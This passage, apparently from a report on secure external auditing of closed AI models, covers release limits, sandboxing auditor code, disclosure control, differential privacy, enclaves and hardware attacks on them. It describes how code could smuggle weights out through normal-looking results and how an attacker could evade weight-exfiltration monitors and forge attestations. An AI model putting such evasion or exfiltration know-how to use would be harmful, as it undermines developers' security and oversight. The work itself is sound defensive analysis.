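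In the probe audit, the number of correct answers can be anything from 0 to 400, so each accuracy figure carries less than nine bits of information. A model with a trillion weights stored at eight bits each takes up eight trillion bits. After 1,000 accuracy figures, the auditor would have received less than 9,000 bits, or about a billionth of the model's size.

This guarantee depends on B covering every way information can leave. The auditor may also see how long a job takes, how large the reply is and which error message appears when it fails. A program could send a secret by finishing quickly for a 0 and slowly for a 1. The service would have to standardise these signals or include them in the count. It would also have to add up the results received by all auditors who might cooperate.

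Even a correct count of the information released doesn't measure how useful it is to an attacker. An attacker may need far less than the whole file to build a useful imitation of the model, and some secrets are very short. If each accuracy figure carries eight bits, 32 of them could reveal a 256-bit encryption key. The limit therefore protects the weights only if the auditor's code can't access the key that decrypts them.

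### Flexible code and safe code

The safest interface would offer a short menu of analyses, such as "train a probe at this layer and report its accuracy". The developer could test each item in advance and know exactly what it returns. This menu would be enough for the first run of the probe audit. It would allow follow-up checks, like the one that exposed the blue team's faulty probe on Oak, only if it accepted new prompts.

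Any short list of permitted operations would exclude some other methods. A list written in 2025 would probably not have included training a natural language autoencoder. McCann-Sayles and Verma's list of operations for Pour Demain's interface also omits fine-tuning, which did more than probes to expose Cedar's hidden abilities.

NNsight is more flexible because it offers small operations instead of complete analyses. It supports all 217 basic operations in PyTorch, the software researchers use for most such experiments, and users can combine them in ways its builders never planned. The intervention graph also makes each experiment easier to check. Before running an experiment, a server could trace every saved value to its origin and reject the job if any value came directly from the weights.

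The software has since moved away from the graph. According to its guide, a newer version of NNsight compiles the researcher's code and runs it in a separate thread, which pauses until the model produces the value the code needs. Since a January 2026 update, NNsight (2026) has sent jobs to the server as source code so that users with different versions of Python can share the server. Ordinary code is convenient for researchers, but it is much harder to check automatically than a list of known operations. Threads in the same program also normally share its memory, which would be dangerous if that memory held secret weights.

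Malicious code can leak weights through results that look normal. In the probe audit, a program with access to the weights could skip the probe, copy eight bits of the weights file and disguise them as an accuracy figure. A checker who sees "93 percent" can't tell whether it is a real result. If an attacker has tampered with the auditor's computer, the auditor may not know about the leak either.

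One defence is for the developer to read the code first. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a system in which each party submits its code for approval before the enclave runs it. *Double Blind Evals* reports that the main bottleneck in such evaluations is now the human work of legal agreements and code review, rather than computing power. A benchmark may need only one review because its program stays the same, but an auditor studying a model's internals may change the program dozens of times. If each review took a working day, a 20-day audit would allow at most 20 versions.

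A better approach would be to restrict what the code can reach. The server could run the auditor's program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that receives the activations from layer 40 but cannot reach the weights, the encryption keys or the internet. The auditor could then change the program without a new review. Malicious code could still hide a few bits in each accuracy figure, but those bits would come from activations on the auditor's own prompts, which are worth very little.

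Some checks, such as fine-tuning and comparing two checkpoints, can't work this way because they have to use the weights directly. For these, the developer could write the programs and let auditors choose only the training examples, the versions and a few settings. Auditors would have less freedom and would need an independent expert to confirm that the programs do what the developer claims. Most of the trial and error in the probe audit happens outside these checks, so auditors would keep their flexibility there.

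### What the developer learns about the audit

An interface on the developer's machines can also show the developer what the auditor suspects. The developer could use the auditor's 2,000 prompts to train its next model until the probe stops working, without making the model behave any more reliably. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that research on access has concentrated on the developer's security and often overlooked the evaluator's, and that people may find it hard to trust an evaluator's independence or results if the evaluator has no privacy.

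Code review makes this worse, because the developer has to read the code to approve it. But in the probe audit, the developer would learn very little from the program, because the same code could separate tests from ordinary work, lies from true statements, or French from German. Almost everything that would identify the auditor's suspicion is in the prompts and labels. The developer could therefore inspect the program while the auditor sends the prompts encrypted, to be decrypted only inside the enclave. Google DeepMind's trial used a similar arrangement to hide benchmark questions from the company.

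This works less well when the method reveals what the auditor is testing for. If a program steers the model along a direction for deception and then grades its answers for sabotage, the developer can fairly easily infer its purpose. The developer would also see which layers the auditor reads and how often, unless the interface hid those choices too.

An automated reviewer might help with such programs. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes an open-source language model that runs inside an enclave and carries out commands on private data once both parties have agreed to them. A similar model could read the auditor's code in private, check it against agreed rules and tell the developer only whether it passed. But an attacker could revise malicious code against their own copy of the open model until it passed, so the reviewer could only supplement the sandbox and the release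 limit.

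## Which audit results are safe to let out?

Limiting how many bits may leave is not enough, because even a small result can reveal sensitive information. An average salary, for example, takes up only a few bytes but can reveal what one person earns. Statistical agencies have detailed rules for deciding when a small result gives away too much. Many of those rules would work for audits, but they are designed to protect people rather than models, and they mostly rely on researchers being honest.

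### How a harmless table can reveal a person

Ritchie (2023), in *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking*, explains the basic rules with a table of alumni:

| Type of education | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 212 | 104 | 316 |
| College | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Vocational school | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Total | 251 | 116 | 367 |

Agencies usually set a minimum number of people for each cell. If the minimum is 10, the agency has to hide the counts for the 8 women who went to college and the 4 who went to vocational school. But a reader could subtract 21 from 29 and get the 8 back. To prevent this, the agency can hide the 21 and the 18 as well. A reader can then work out only that between 0 and 12 women went to college.

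According to Ritchie, 3 is the only minimum group size with a clear statistical justification, because if an agency publishes the total salary of two people, either of them can subtract their own and learn the other's. Most organisations now use 5 or 10, partly to leave a margin for error.

Requiring a minimum number of contributors offers little protection when one is much larger than the rest. Suppose five firms have sales of £90 million, £4 million, £3 million, £2 million and £1 million, and an agency publishes the total of £100 million. The second-largest firm can subtract its own sales and conclude that the largest sells at most £96 million, which is within 7 percent of the true figure. Dominance rules are meant to catch such cases. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) describes a common one, which blocks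 a total if its few largest contributors make up more than a set share of it.

Two results can also be harmless separately but reveal someone together. In Ritchie's example, the 16 people in a village earn £49,125 on average. A researcher decides to leave out the highest earner as an outlier and publishes a second average of £32,400 for the other 15. Anyone who has both figures can work out the missing salary:

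16 × £49,125 − 15 × £32,400 = £300,000

Average activations can expose a single conversation through differencing, which means comparing two results whose data differ by one record. Suppose an auditor exports the average activation for 100 customer conversations, and later the average for the same 100 plus one more. Multiplying the second average by 101 and subtracting 100 times the first gives the activation for the added conversation, from which an attacker may be able to recover what the customer wrote. Some probes and steering directions are the difference between two averages, so an audit service would have to compare each new one with those it had already released.

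### Fixed rules and trained checkers

Some agencies treat the minimum count as a fixed rule, but a fixed rule can't account for what a table means. Preen and colleagues give the example of a zero in a table. A rule against zeros would block a table showing that nobody in a region earns more than a certain amount, which reveals something about everyone who lives there. It would also block a table showing that nobody born without a particular organ developed cancer in it, which reveals nothing.

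Other agencies use the rule as a starting point and let trained checkers make exceptions. A researcher can ask for an exception if the result reveals nothing confidential, the detail matters to the research, and the researcher seldom makes such requests. A checker can also be stricter than the rule, such as when the data are especially sensitive. Ritchie and Elliot, in *Principles- versus rules-based output statistical disclosure control in remote access environments*, note that people increasingly recognize that this approach can be more secure. One reason is that an agency can set a high minimum without blocking good research, because researchers can still request an exception.

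Ritchie estimates that about 90 percent of requests to release results are routine enough for software to handle, 9 percent need some human judgement, and 1 percent need an expert because the type of result is new. An audit service could divide its work the same way, for example by releasing accuracy figures automatically and having an expert review the first request to export a new kind of steering direction.

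Human checking is slow mainly because requests have to wait. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) covers 447 requests made between July 2021 and October 2022. Checkers answered 49 percent within two days and 91 percent within seven. But when they timed 75 reviews, about 55 percent took less than ten minutes and 95 percent less than half an hour. Running the analysis takes even less time. *Five safes task execution service* describes a system for sending analyses to secure environments and reports that two simple test analyses took between 21 and 51 seconds from submission to result. An audit service could therefore save more time by having checkers on call than by buying faster machines.

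These figures don't show how often checkers release something they should have kept back. OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* requires two people to check each output independently, and ONS has the same rule, which suggests that neither organisation expects one person to catch every problem. ONS recently completed a 14-month trial that compared manual checks with a semi-automated tool, but *SOAR*, a summary by DARE UK, the research programme that funded the trial, gives no error rates for either method.

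Another limitation of output checks matters more for audits. Ritchie says they are designed to catch mistakes and poor statistics, not deliberate deception, because a checker probably couldn't detect a falsified result. Agencies rely on vetting to keep dishonest researchers out. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues point out in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* that most researchers have little reason to hide records in their results, since they can already see those records. People who send in code without seeing the data do have a reason, at least in theory. Ritchie and colleagues think the risk is small for ordinary statistics because anyone who read the code would notice the trick.

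An auditor of a closed model is in the same position as those remote users. Audit code is also more complicated than a typical regression, so a reviewer would be less likely to spot a trick in it. This is another reason to run it in a sandbox.

### What software can check

SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) is a free set of tools that does part of the checker's work. A researcher writes an ordinary command in Python, R or Stata, then repeats it with "acro" in front. The software produces the same table or regression, tests it against the agency's limits, and marks it as a pass, a fail or a case for review. The researcher can immediately hide small cells or round the numbers, or explain why the result deserves an exception. A human checker then sees the result, the tests and any explanation together.

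A pass means only that the result has met the minimum checks that staff would otherwise do by hand. Preen and colleagues state that the tool does not yet check for differencing between tables. It assesses each result as the researcher produces it, and to compare that result with earlier ones, it would have to find them and identify exactly which records each one used. This would be easier for an audit service that recorded every prompt, layer and model version from the start. The service could then refuse to release a second average if the data behind it differed from the data behind an earlier one by a single conversation.

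DataSHIELD, another system, tries to avoid human checking altogether by giving researchers a restricted set of commands. Preen and colleagues object that some of its rules differ from standard practice. For example, it can allow minimum and maximum values, which often belong to one person.

British data centres are still working out how to use SACRO. DARE UK's *SOAR making research output checking faster and safer* reported that the Python version worked inside the ONS system early in the trial, but the Stata and R versions had compatibility problems. A separate trial at the UK Data Service, described in *SOCRATES*, was due to run until October 2026. An audit service may have fewer such problems because it can require all auditors to use the same software.

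### Releasing a trained model

Checkers can read a table but not a model with millions of parameters. Some kinds of model even store training records, and Ritchie and colleagues show a very simple model whose file contains all four records used to train it. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) looked at how secure research facilities dealt with model files and found that they lacked mature processes and tools for checking them. A facility could keep every trained model inside, but *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) points out that other researchers then couldn't reproduce the results.

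The British project GRAIMATTER produced guidance on this problem, published as DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022). It gives a data centre two main options. The centre can keep the model on a secure server and limit who may query it and how often, or it can test the model and release it if the risk is low enough.

To test a model, the centre sets aside some records that the researcher never sees. After the researcher trains the model, staff attack it by trying to work out which records it was trained on and which were held back. If they succeed, the model has retained information about individual people. Staff should also confirm that the model is much smaller than its training data, since a large file could contain a copy of the data. They should read the training code too, for signs that someone has hidden records in the model.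 *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) describes SACRO-ML, a package that automates the attacks.

The guidance sets no single pass mark. Staff need considerable machine learning experience to interpret the attacks, and an attack alone can't show whether a disclosure would matter. The GRAIMATTER team found no known case of a trained model leaking personal data, but it recommended introducing controls before that happened.

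A probe is also a trained model, so these tests could help an audit service decide whether to release one. If the auditor trained the probe on customers' conversations, the service should test whether it reveals whose conversations were used. This test is unnecessary if the auditor used invented prompts, which contain no personal information. Passing the test would not show that the probe is safe for the developer, because GRAIMATTER's tests are meant to protect a model's training records, not the large model that produced the activations.

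### Reconstruction and privacy budgets

Differencing uses two results to reveal one record. With enough results, an attacker can reconstruct almost an entire dataset. Suppose a clinic has four patients, A, B, C and D, and will only say how many people in a group of three have a disease.

| Group | Number with the disease |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 |
| A, B, D | 1 |
| A, C, D | 2 |
| B, C, D | 1 |

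No single answer identifies a patient. But each patient appears in three groups, so the answers add up to three times the number of patients who are ill. The sum is 6, so two patients are ill. Group A, B, C includes both of them, so D is healthy. Group A, C, D also includes both, so B is healthy, and A and C are ill.

Adding small errors to the clinic's answers wouldn't protect its patients. In *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003), Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim considered a database of n people with one secret yes-or-no value each, and an attacker who can ask for the approximate number of yeses in any group. They proved that if the errors are much smaller than √n, the attacker can recover nearly all of the values by asking about a manageable number of random groups and doing a practical amount of computation. For 10,000 patients, √n is 100, so being off by two or three in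 each answer would protect almost nobody. OpenDP's *Privacy Attacks Repository* lists a later paper by Aloni Cohen and Nissim that applied this kind of attack in practice.

An auditor could do the same with customer conversations. If the service reports how many conversations in any chosen group score above a certain level, the counts for enough overlapping groups will reveal which conversations did. Releasing only combined results therefore doesn't protect individual conversations if auditors can choose the groups freely and ask as often as they like.

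Differential privacy limits this kind of leak by adding random noise to each answer. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be the procedure that produces the answer. In its simplest form, the requirement is

Pr[M(D) gives result r] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) gives result r]

for every possible result r. The number ε sets how much any one record can affect the probabilities. If ε is 0.1, changing one record can make a result at most about 1.11 times as likely, so the result tells an attacker very little about that record.

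Ritchie warns that this guarantee covers one query and that several queries together can still disclose something. A privacy budget accounts for this by adding up the ε of each answer. Ten answers at 0.1 each use at most 1 in total, which means that adding or removing one record can change the probability of any set of answers by a factor of at most about 2.7. When the budget runs out, the service stops answering questions about those records.

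For an audit of customer conversations, the loss of accuracy may be acceptable. A standard way to protect a count with ε = 0.1 adds noise that changes it by about 10 on average. If the count covers 1,000 conversations, the reported share is off by about one percentage point, but with 20 conversations the result would be useless. Training whole models this way is harder. According to DARE UK's guidance, the noise needed for acceptable privacy usually makes them too inaccurate.

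### Why differential privacy does not protect the weights

Differential privacy protects any single record by making sure that the result would look much the same without it. A developer who uses it during training could publish the finished weights without revealing much about any person or document in the training data, but it does nothing to keep the weights themselves secret.

A service could instead treat each weight as a record and add noise to the audit results. An attacker would then learn little about any single weight, but the guarantee is much weaker for the full set of weights, which is what an attacker wants. For a group of N records, ε becomes N × ε. If ε is 0.1 for one record, it rises to 0.5 for five conversations from the same customer, which is still a meaningful limit. For a trillion weights, it rises to 100 billion, which is too high to limit what an attacker could learn.

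Adding more noise can't solve this problem. To hide the whole set of weights in the same sense, the service would have to return much the same results whichever model it was running, so the auditor would learn nothing about the model. A developer can use a privacy budget for its customers' data, but to protect the weights it needs to limit how much information leaves and what kind.

### Sorting audit results

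The table below applies these ideas to a model with a trillion weights, 100 layers and a width of 8,192. It assumes one byte per weight and two bytes per activation, probe coefficient or gradient value. The table is a proposal, not an existing standard.

| Result | Approximate size | Main risk | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure | A few bytes | Can reveal individual customers if groups are small or overlap | Release automatically above a minimum number of prompts |
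| Effect size, such as the change in deception after steering | A few bytes | Can point to a weakness in a safeguard | Release automatically, with a human check if it concerns safeguards |
| Example transcript | A few kilobytes | Can contain private text, dangerous instructions or reasoning worth copying | A person reads each one; limit the total |
| Probe vector | 16 kilobytes | Can reveal activations or help someone train a model to evade the probe | Keep on the server unless the auditor gives a good reason |
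| Raw activations | 16 kilobytes per token at one layer | Can reveal prompts and parts of the model | Keep on the server |
| Gradients | 16 kilobytes per token at one layer; 2 terabytes for all the weights | Can reveal weights quickly | Use on the server and release only the findings |

Transcripts can be among the most sensitive results, even though they are much closer in size to accuracy figures than to raw activations. They can also be hard to do without, because auditors need to read some answers to check a grader that runs on the server. A service could release a few dozen transcripts for this purpose, after a checker removes anything dangerous.

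Keeping probes on the server also prevents other researchers from repeating the test elsewhere. The service could store each probe with its training prompts so that another approved auditor could run it on the same model later. Most results in the illustrative probe audit, which returned a single accuracy figure, would need no human review.

### What a daily limit can stop

A trillion one-byte weights take up one terabyte, or a million megabytes. If an audit service releases at most one megabyte a day, an attacker would need about 2,700 years to extract them all. Even with a limit 100 times higher, the theft would take 27 years, and the model would be worth little by then.

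Activations are much larger than they look. At two bytes per number, one token produces

8,192 × 2 × 100 = 1,638,400 bytes

or about 1.6 megabytes across all 100 layers. A million tokens would produce more than 1.6 terabytes, which is larger than the model itself. Under the one-megabyte limit, an auditor couldn't take out the full activations for even one token. They could take out one layer's activation for about 60 tokens a day, or thousands of probe scores.

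The limit has to cover all users together. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who splits a model among 10,000 servers, each of which leaks a small part. If each server were allowed one megabyte a day, a one-terabyte model could leak in full in 100 days.

A daily limit does much less to prevent distillation. One megabyte of plain text is roughly 170,000 words, so a limit of one megabyte a day would allow more than three million words over a 20-day audit. Those words could be valuable if they contained the model's hidden reasoning on difficult problems. The developer needs a separate limit on text, and a stricter one for text that ordinary customers can't obtain. Limits on volume help even less with short secrets, such as an encryption key or a one-sentence method for getting around a safety filter.

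### Detecting weights hidden in ordinary answers

A developer can set a low limit on how much data leaves in an audit, but not on its whole service, because customers may download hundreds of gigabytes of answers a day. Someone who took control of a server could hide pieces of the weights in the word choices of answers that still read normally. Rinberg and colleagues note that filters for strange-looking text are easy to evade, so they propose checking whether the model would have chosen those words.

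A language model normally uses random numbers to choose among likely tokens. If the developer records the starting value for those numbers, a separate trusted server can repeat the calculation and compare the results. Small numerical differences between machines sometimes change a token, so the comparison has to allow some mismatches. In tests on a model with about 30 billion parameters, this check cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5 percent of the output. For a one-terabyte model whose servers send out about a terabyte a day, Rinberg and colleagues estimate that the check would increase the time needed to steal the weights from about one day to more than 200.

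A patient attacker could still hide among the honest mismatches. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found at least one mismatch in 41 to 87 percent of honest answers, depending on the model. Their monitor therefore combines evidence from many answers into a running score, which rises when suspicious mismatches are more common than usual and falls when they are not. The alarm level keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 percent if the traffic resembles the honest answers used to set up the monitor.

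When the simulated attacker didn't know the random starting value, the monitor typically raised an alarm within 6 to 14 answers, and it never flagged honest traffic. An attacker who knew the value could limit changes to places where honest mismatches were common. On one model, such an attacker leaked about 0.03 bits per token over 250 answers without being detected. At that rate, leaking a terabyte of weights would take about 260 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit key would take fewer than 9,000. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that slowing the theft of weights doesn't prevent the loss of small secrets.

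An audit service could use the same kind of check to detect tampering with the server that produced a result. The check would not catch a malicious program submitted from an auditor's account, because the trusted server would run the same program and get the same result. Similarly, Rinberg and colleagues say their method offers no defence if a model reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour.

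## Can secure hardware protect both the model and the auditor's tests?

Limits on outputs restrict what an auditor can take away, but whoever runs the server can still copy what is on it. A developer could copy the auditor's tests, and an auditor or cloud company could copy the weights. A secure enclave is meant to prevent both. This part of a processor encrypts what it is working on so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. The processor also provides an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which software it is running.

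In 2026 Google used an enclave to let outsiders test a closed model on prompts that Google was not supposed to see. The trial is good evidence that two organisations can run an evaluation without revealing their secrets to each other. But it covered only prompts and answers, and since 2025 research teams have found several ways to defeat this kind of hardware.

### How an enclave earns trust

Suppose an auditor wants to send 2,000 secret prompts to a model on someone else's machine. *Double Blind Evals* identifies two ways the machine's operator could cheat: reading the data, or running a different program from the one requested and sending back false results. An enclave guards against both in five steps.

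1. The manufacturer burns a secret number into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from it, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in the processor's memory. It destroys this key when the enclave stops.
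3. As the software loads, each layer computes a hash of the next one. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes.
4. The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys for communication. The chip signs a report containing the fingerprints, the public key from that pair, and a random number that the auditor has just sent.
5. The auditor checks the signature, the random number and the fingerprints. If all three are right, the auditor encrypts the prompts so that only this enclave can read them, and sends them.

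The developer makes the same checks before sending the weights. Without the random number, an operator could replay an old report from when the machine was running software that had not been tampered with.

The fingerprints usually form a chain. If H is the hash function, then

m₁ = H(firmware)

m₂ = H(m₁, operating system)

m₃ = H(m₂, application)

A change to the operating system alters m₂ and therefore m₃, so the auditor can detect a change in any layer by comparing one final value.

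A large model also needs AI chips, so the enclave has to extend to them. NVIDIA's H100 was the first AI chip to support this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the system encrypts the link between the main processor and the AI chip, which releases the link's keys only after the attestation passes. But once the weights arrive, according to *CloakLM* (2026), they sit unencrypted in the AI chip's own memory, because decrypting them at every step would be too slow. Access controls keep other software away from them.

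### Why outsiders must be able to rebuild the software

An auditor who sees the same software fingerprint every week knows that the software hasn't changed, but not whether it copies every prompt to a file for the developer.

To let auditors check which code the number represents, the enclave's builders publish the source code and make the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the source gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Ordinary builds often produce different files from the same source, for example because the compiler writes the current time into the file. The auditor can read the source, compile it and compare the resulting fingerprint with the one in the chip's report, or leave this to someone they trust. Anyone can run this check, so a single person who finds a mismatch and publishes it can expose a substitution.

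The software must also leave out certain features. If the operating system allows remote login, an administrator could log in after the attestation and change the program, and the signed report would still look correct. Enclave software therefore has no remote login, keyboard or screen, and it restricts outgoing messages.

Only Intel or AMD can rebuild the lowest layers, the chip's microcode and security firmware. *Double Blind Evals* treats this as unavoidable, since users already rely on the same manufacturer to sign the attestation. Every customer also gets the same firmware, so a machine's operator can't use it to target one victim.

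Published source code can still contain mistakes. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the enclave system that Meta built to process WhatsApp messages with AI and found 28 issues, eight of them serious enough that attackers could have bypassed the privacy protections (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). An audit service would need a similar review before anyone trusted it with weights.

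### The 2024 pilot

An enclave protects its user from the machine's operator, but an evaluation has two users who also need protection from each other. In the classic example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could start an enclave with a short public program that accepts both balances, returns the richer person's name, deletes everything and shuts down. Both would check the attestation before entering their balance.

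OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried the equivalent for AI in 2024 with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the pilot in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's own model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the secret test. The pilot ran on Microsoft's cloud, in an enclave that combined an AMD processor with an H100.

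OpenMined's PySyft software coordinated the work. Each organisation supplied a mock version of its asset, with the same format but invented contents, so that a researcher could write and debug the evaluation without seeing the real asset. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the code, checked the enclave, and released the real model and data to it. The enclave shut down after it returned the results.

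The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call, even though the test was tiny and involved nothing secret. Moving the files, running the evaluation and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. Participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. They also found that the process showed them too much technical detail, and asked for something closer to the padlock icon in a web browser. The pilot left the model's architecture fully visible to the researcher, which is harmless for GPT-2 but unacceptable for most commercial models.

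### Testing Gemini on secret prompts

*Double Blind Evals* reports the first use of the method on real secrets. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller closed models, on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute separately tested the model on its own private prompts, written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

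Google and the evaluators both had a practical reason to want this. If test questions get into training data, a good score means little, and *Double Blind Evals* cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. Evaluators usually have to send their questions through the developer's interface and rely on a promise that nobody will store them.

The procedure resembles that of the 2024 pilot. The developer publishes a mock interface, and the evaluator writes code against it. Both parties check the attestation, and each sends its secrets to the enclave over an encrypted connection. Code runs only after both have approved it. Whoever starts the enclave can switch it off but has no other special powers. In the AVERI test, the enclave ran on Google's cloud with an Intel processor and one H100. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers, and had its own staff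 judge them.

Mutual approval is harder here than for the millionaires, because the code itself can be secret. Google doesn't want to show outsiders how it runs Gemini, and an evaluator may not want to reveal its scoring method. PySyft therefore lets each side black out parts of its code. A companion tool, syft-restrict, checks that the hidden lines call only functions on an approved list, such as those that add or multiply arrays of numbers. None of these functions can open a network connection, so the other side knows that the lines it can't read have no direct way to send its data out.

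This protects the secrecy of a test better than its accuracy. Hidden code that only adds and multiplies could still make the model's answers safer whenever a prompt resembled a benchmark question. Bicakci (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, which concerns public agencies that use AI to score grant applications. Attestation can establish that the declared model processed an unaltered input and that nobody changed the output, but not that the result is fair or correct.

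*Double Blind Evals* cites a 2023 article by NVIDIA engineers for its figure that the enclave adds less than 5 percent to computing time. This is plausible for ordinary questions and answers. Hazy Research, a Stanford group, measured just under 1 percent of added delay for a 32-billion-parameter model with long inputs in *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), although Pour Demain's figure for GLM-5.1 was somewhat above 5 percent.

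### How much the evaluators still had to trust Google

The technical report on Google's double-blind evaluation pilot lists several points at which the evaluators had to trust Google. It therefore supports a weaker claim than Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), which stated that Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts.

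Gemini normally runs on software that includes Google's own private components. Replacing them with open-source equivalents would have taken too much engineering work, so nobody outside Google could inspect all the code, and the approved-list check didn't cover all of it either. Google told AVERI, which accepted this. The operating system was also not fully reproducible. Google publishes its source and expected fingerprints, and outsiders have validated the build process, but each build uses private signing keys, so nobody else can produce the same file. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

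According to *Double Blind Evals*, an enclave is secure if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer are unlikely to conspire against its user. This assumption is reasonable when neither user has ties to the cloud provider, but in this trial the cloud provider was also the developer that the evaluators were hiding their prompts from.

The arrangement was still better than a promise not to keep logs. Prompts often leak by accident, when a routine system saves them and someone later includes the file in training data. The enclave made that much less likely, and Google would probably have had to subvert its own system on purpose to read the prompts. An evaluator worried about deliberate cheating would want to see the remaining code and have a different company host the enclave and verify the attestation.

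Google took little risk with its weights, because they never left its own cloud. The trial therefore doesn't show that a developer would trust an enclave in somebody else's building, as a neutral host would require.

The model was also small enough to fit on one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would need at least 13 such chips just to hold the weights. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), NVIDIA's H100 generation assigns a whole connected group of chips to one customer, while newer Blackwell systems can split a group into protected sets of up to eight. A model that needs more than eight chips has to run across several machines, with encryption between them. Trask and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between many chips could reveal proprietary information about a model, so a larger system would need new defences as well as more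 hardware.

### What probes would require

The Gemini trial protected prompts and the answers that evaluators scored, but it did not demonstrate that anyone could read activations, train a probe or steer the model. AVERI therefore had black-box access with unusually good secrecy. Pour Demain's trial of GLM-5.1 did read activations, inside an enclave built from eight H200 chips, but that model's weights were public. Reading a private model's activations while keeping the auditor's tests secret would require several additions.

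The first is software inside the enclave that copies activations as the model runs. An enclave blocks the machine's operator from inspecting its memory, so nobody can attach a measuring tool from outside. Pour Demain used vllm-lens, which adds small pieces of Python to vLLM, an open-source program for running models. Gemini runs on Google's own server software, so Google would have to build an equivalent tool or move the model to open-source components, which it had already found to be too much work.

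The approved list of functions would also no longer be enough. It prevents hidden code from opening a network connection, but that code can still hide weights in a probe's results, which are allowed to leave the enclave. The enclave would therefore need the same sandbox and release limits as any remote probing service, and both parties would have to check them as part of the enclave's software.

Auditors would also need to use the same enclave for days, but the published procedure shuts it down after one evaluation. The 2024 pilot needed almost 27 minutes of discussion. If each revision of a probe needed as much, 30 revisions would take more than 13 hours, so the two sides would do better to approve the sandbox once than every program separately.

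Finally, a probe has to be kept between sessions. The chip destroys its memory key when the enclave stops, so the service would have to store the probe encrypted and release the probe's decryption key only to a later enclave that passes the same attestation. None of this requires a new scientific idea. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company supplied Pour Demain's platform, think that even tools not designed for enclaves work well enough.

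### Attacks on the hardware

An enclave is useful only if the chip's secrets stay secret and its reports are true. Since 2025, several teams have shown that someone with access to a server can extract the secrets or fake the reports, often with cheap equipment.

Most of the physical attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. In 2025 researchers at KU Leuven built one for less than 50 euros and used it to extract protected data from servers, an attack they called Battering RAM. It worked only with DDR4, an older type of memory. SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD replied that attacks requiring physical access are outside the scope of their products' protections. Intel also pointed to an extra encryption feature on some of its processors and advised customers to guard their machines.

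*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, first published in October 2025, that also works on servers with newer DDR5 memory and uses equipment costing under $1,000. Intel's server processors always encrypt the same data in the same memory location the same way, so the team could watch memory traffic for repeated patterns and recover a key that Intel machines use for attestation. With that key, it could sign false reports for computers that had no protection. It could also present another computer's NVIDIA attestation as its own and run work on an unprotected AI chip. A developer that relied on such a report would send its weights to the attacker.

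The manufacturers did not change their position. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) adds that AMD plans not to fix them. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the memory encryption of existing processors with an update.

In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues' *DDRop* described an attack that interferes with memory instead of only watching it. Their device, built from $159 of parts, makes the memory silently ignore some of the processor's updates. The processor then reads old data as if it were current, because the encryption cannot verify when data was written. On Intel's TDX, the type of enclave used in the Gemini trial, the team gave a machine with a hidden back door the fingerprint of a trusted one. The attacker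 must already control the server's software and needs one short visit to install the device. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes it as the first active attack of this kind on DDR5. The team told Intel and AMD about it before publishing.

Other attacks don't require physical access to the server. *Mior* (2026) describes how a server's operator can use software alone to read enclave memory and forge attestations on AMD processors. *TDXRay* describes an attack closer to the auditor's problem, in which a cloud operator infers prompts even though the memory is encrypted. Before a model processes a prompt, ordinary software splits the text into tokens by looking them up in a table, and the operator can watch which parts of memory this software touches. Intel replies in *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the enclave can prevent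 this if it follows the company's guidance. An evaluator should therefore ask whether the developer's software follows that guidance, because the attestation identifies the software but doesn't certify that it resists such spying.

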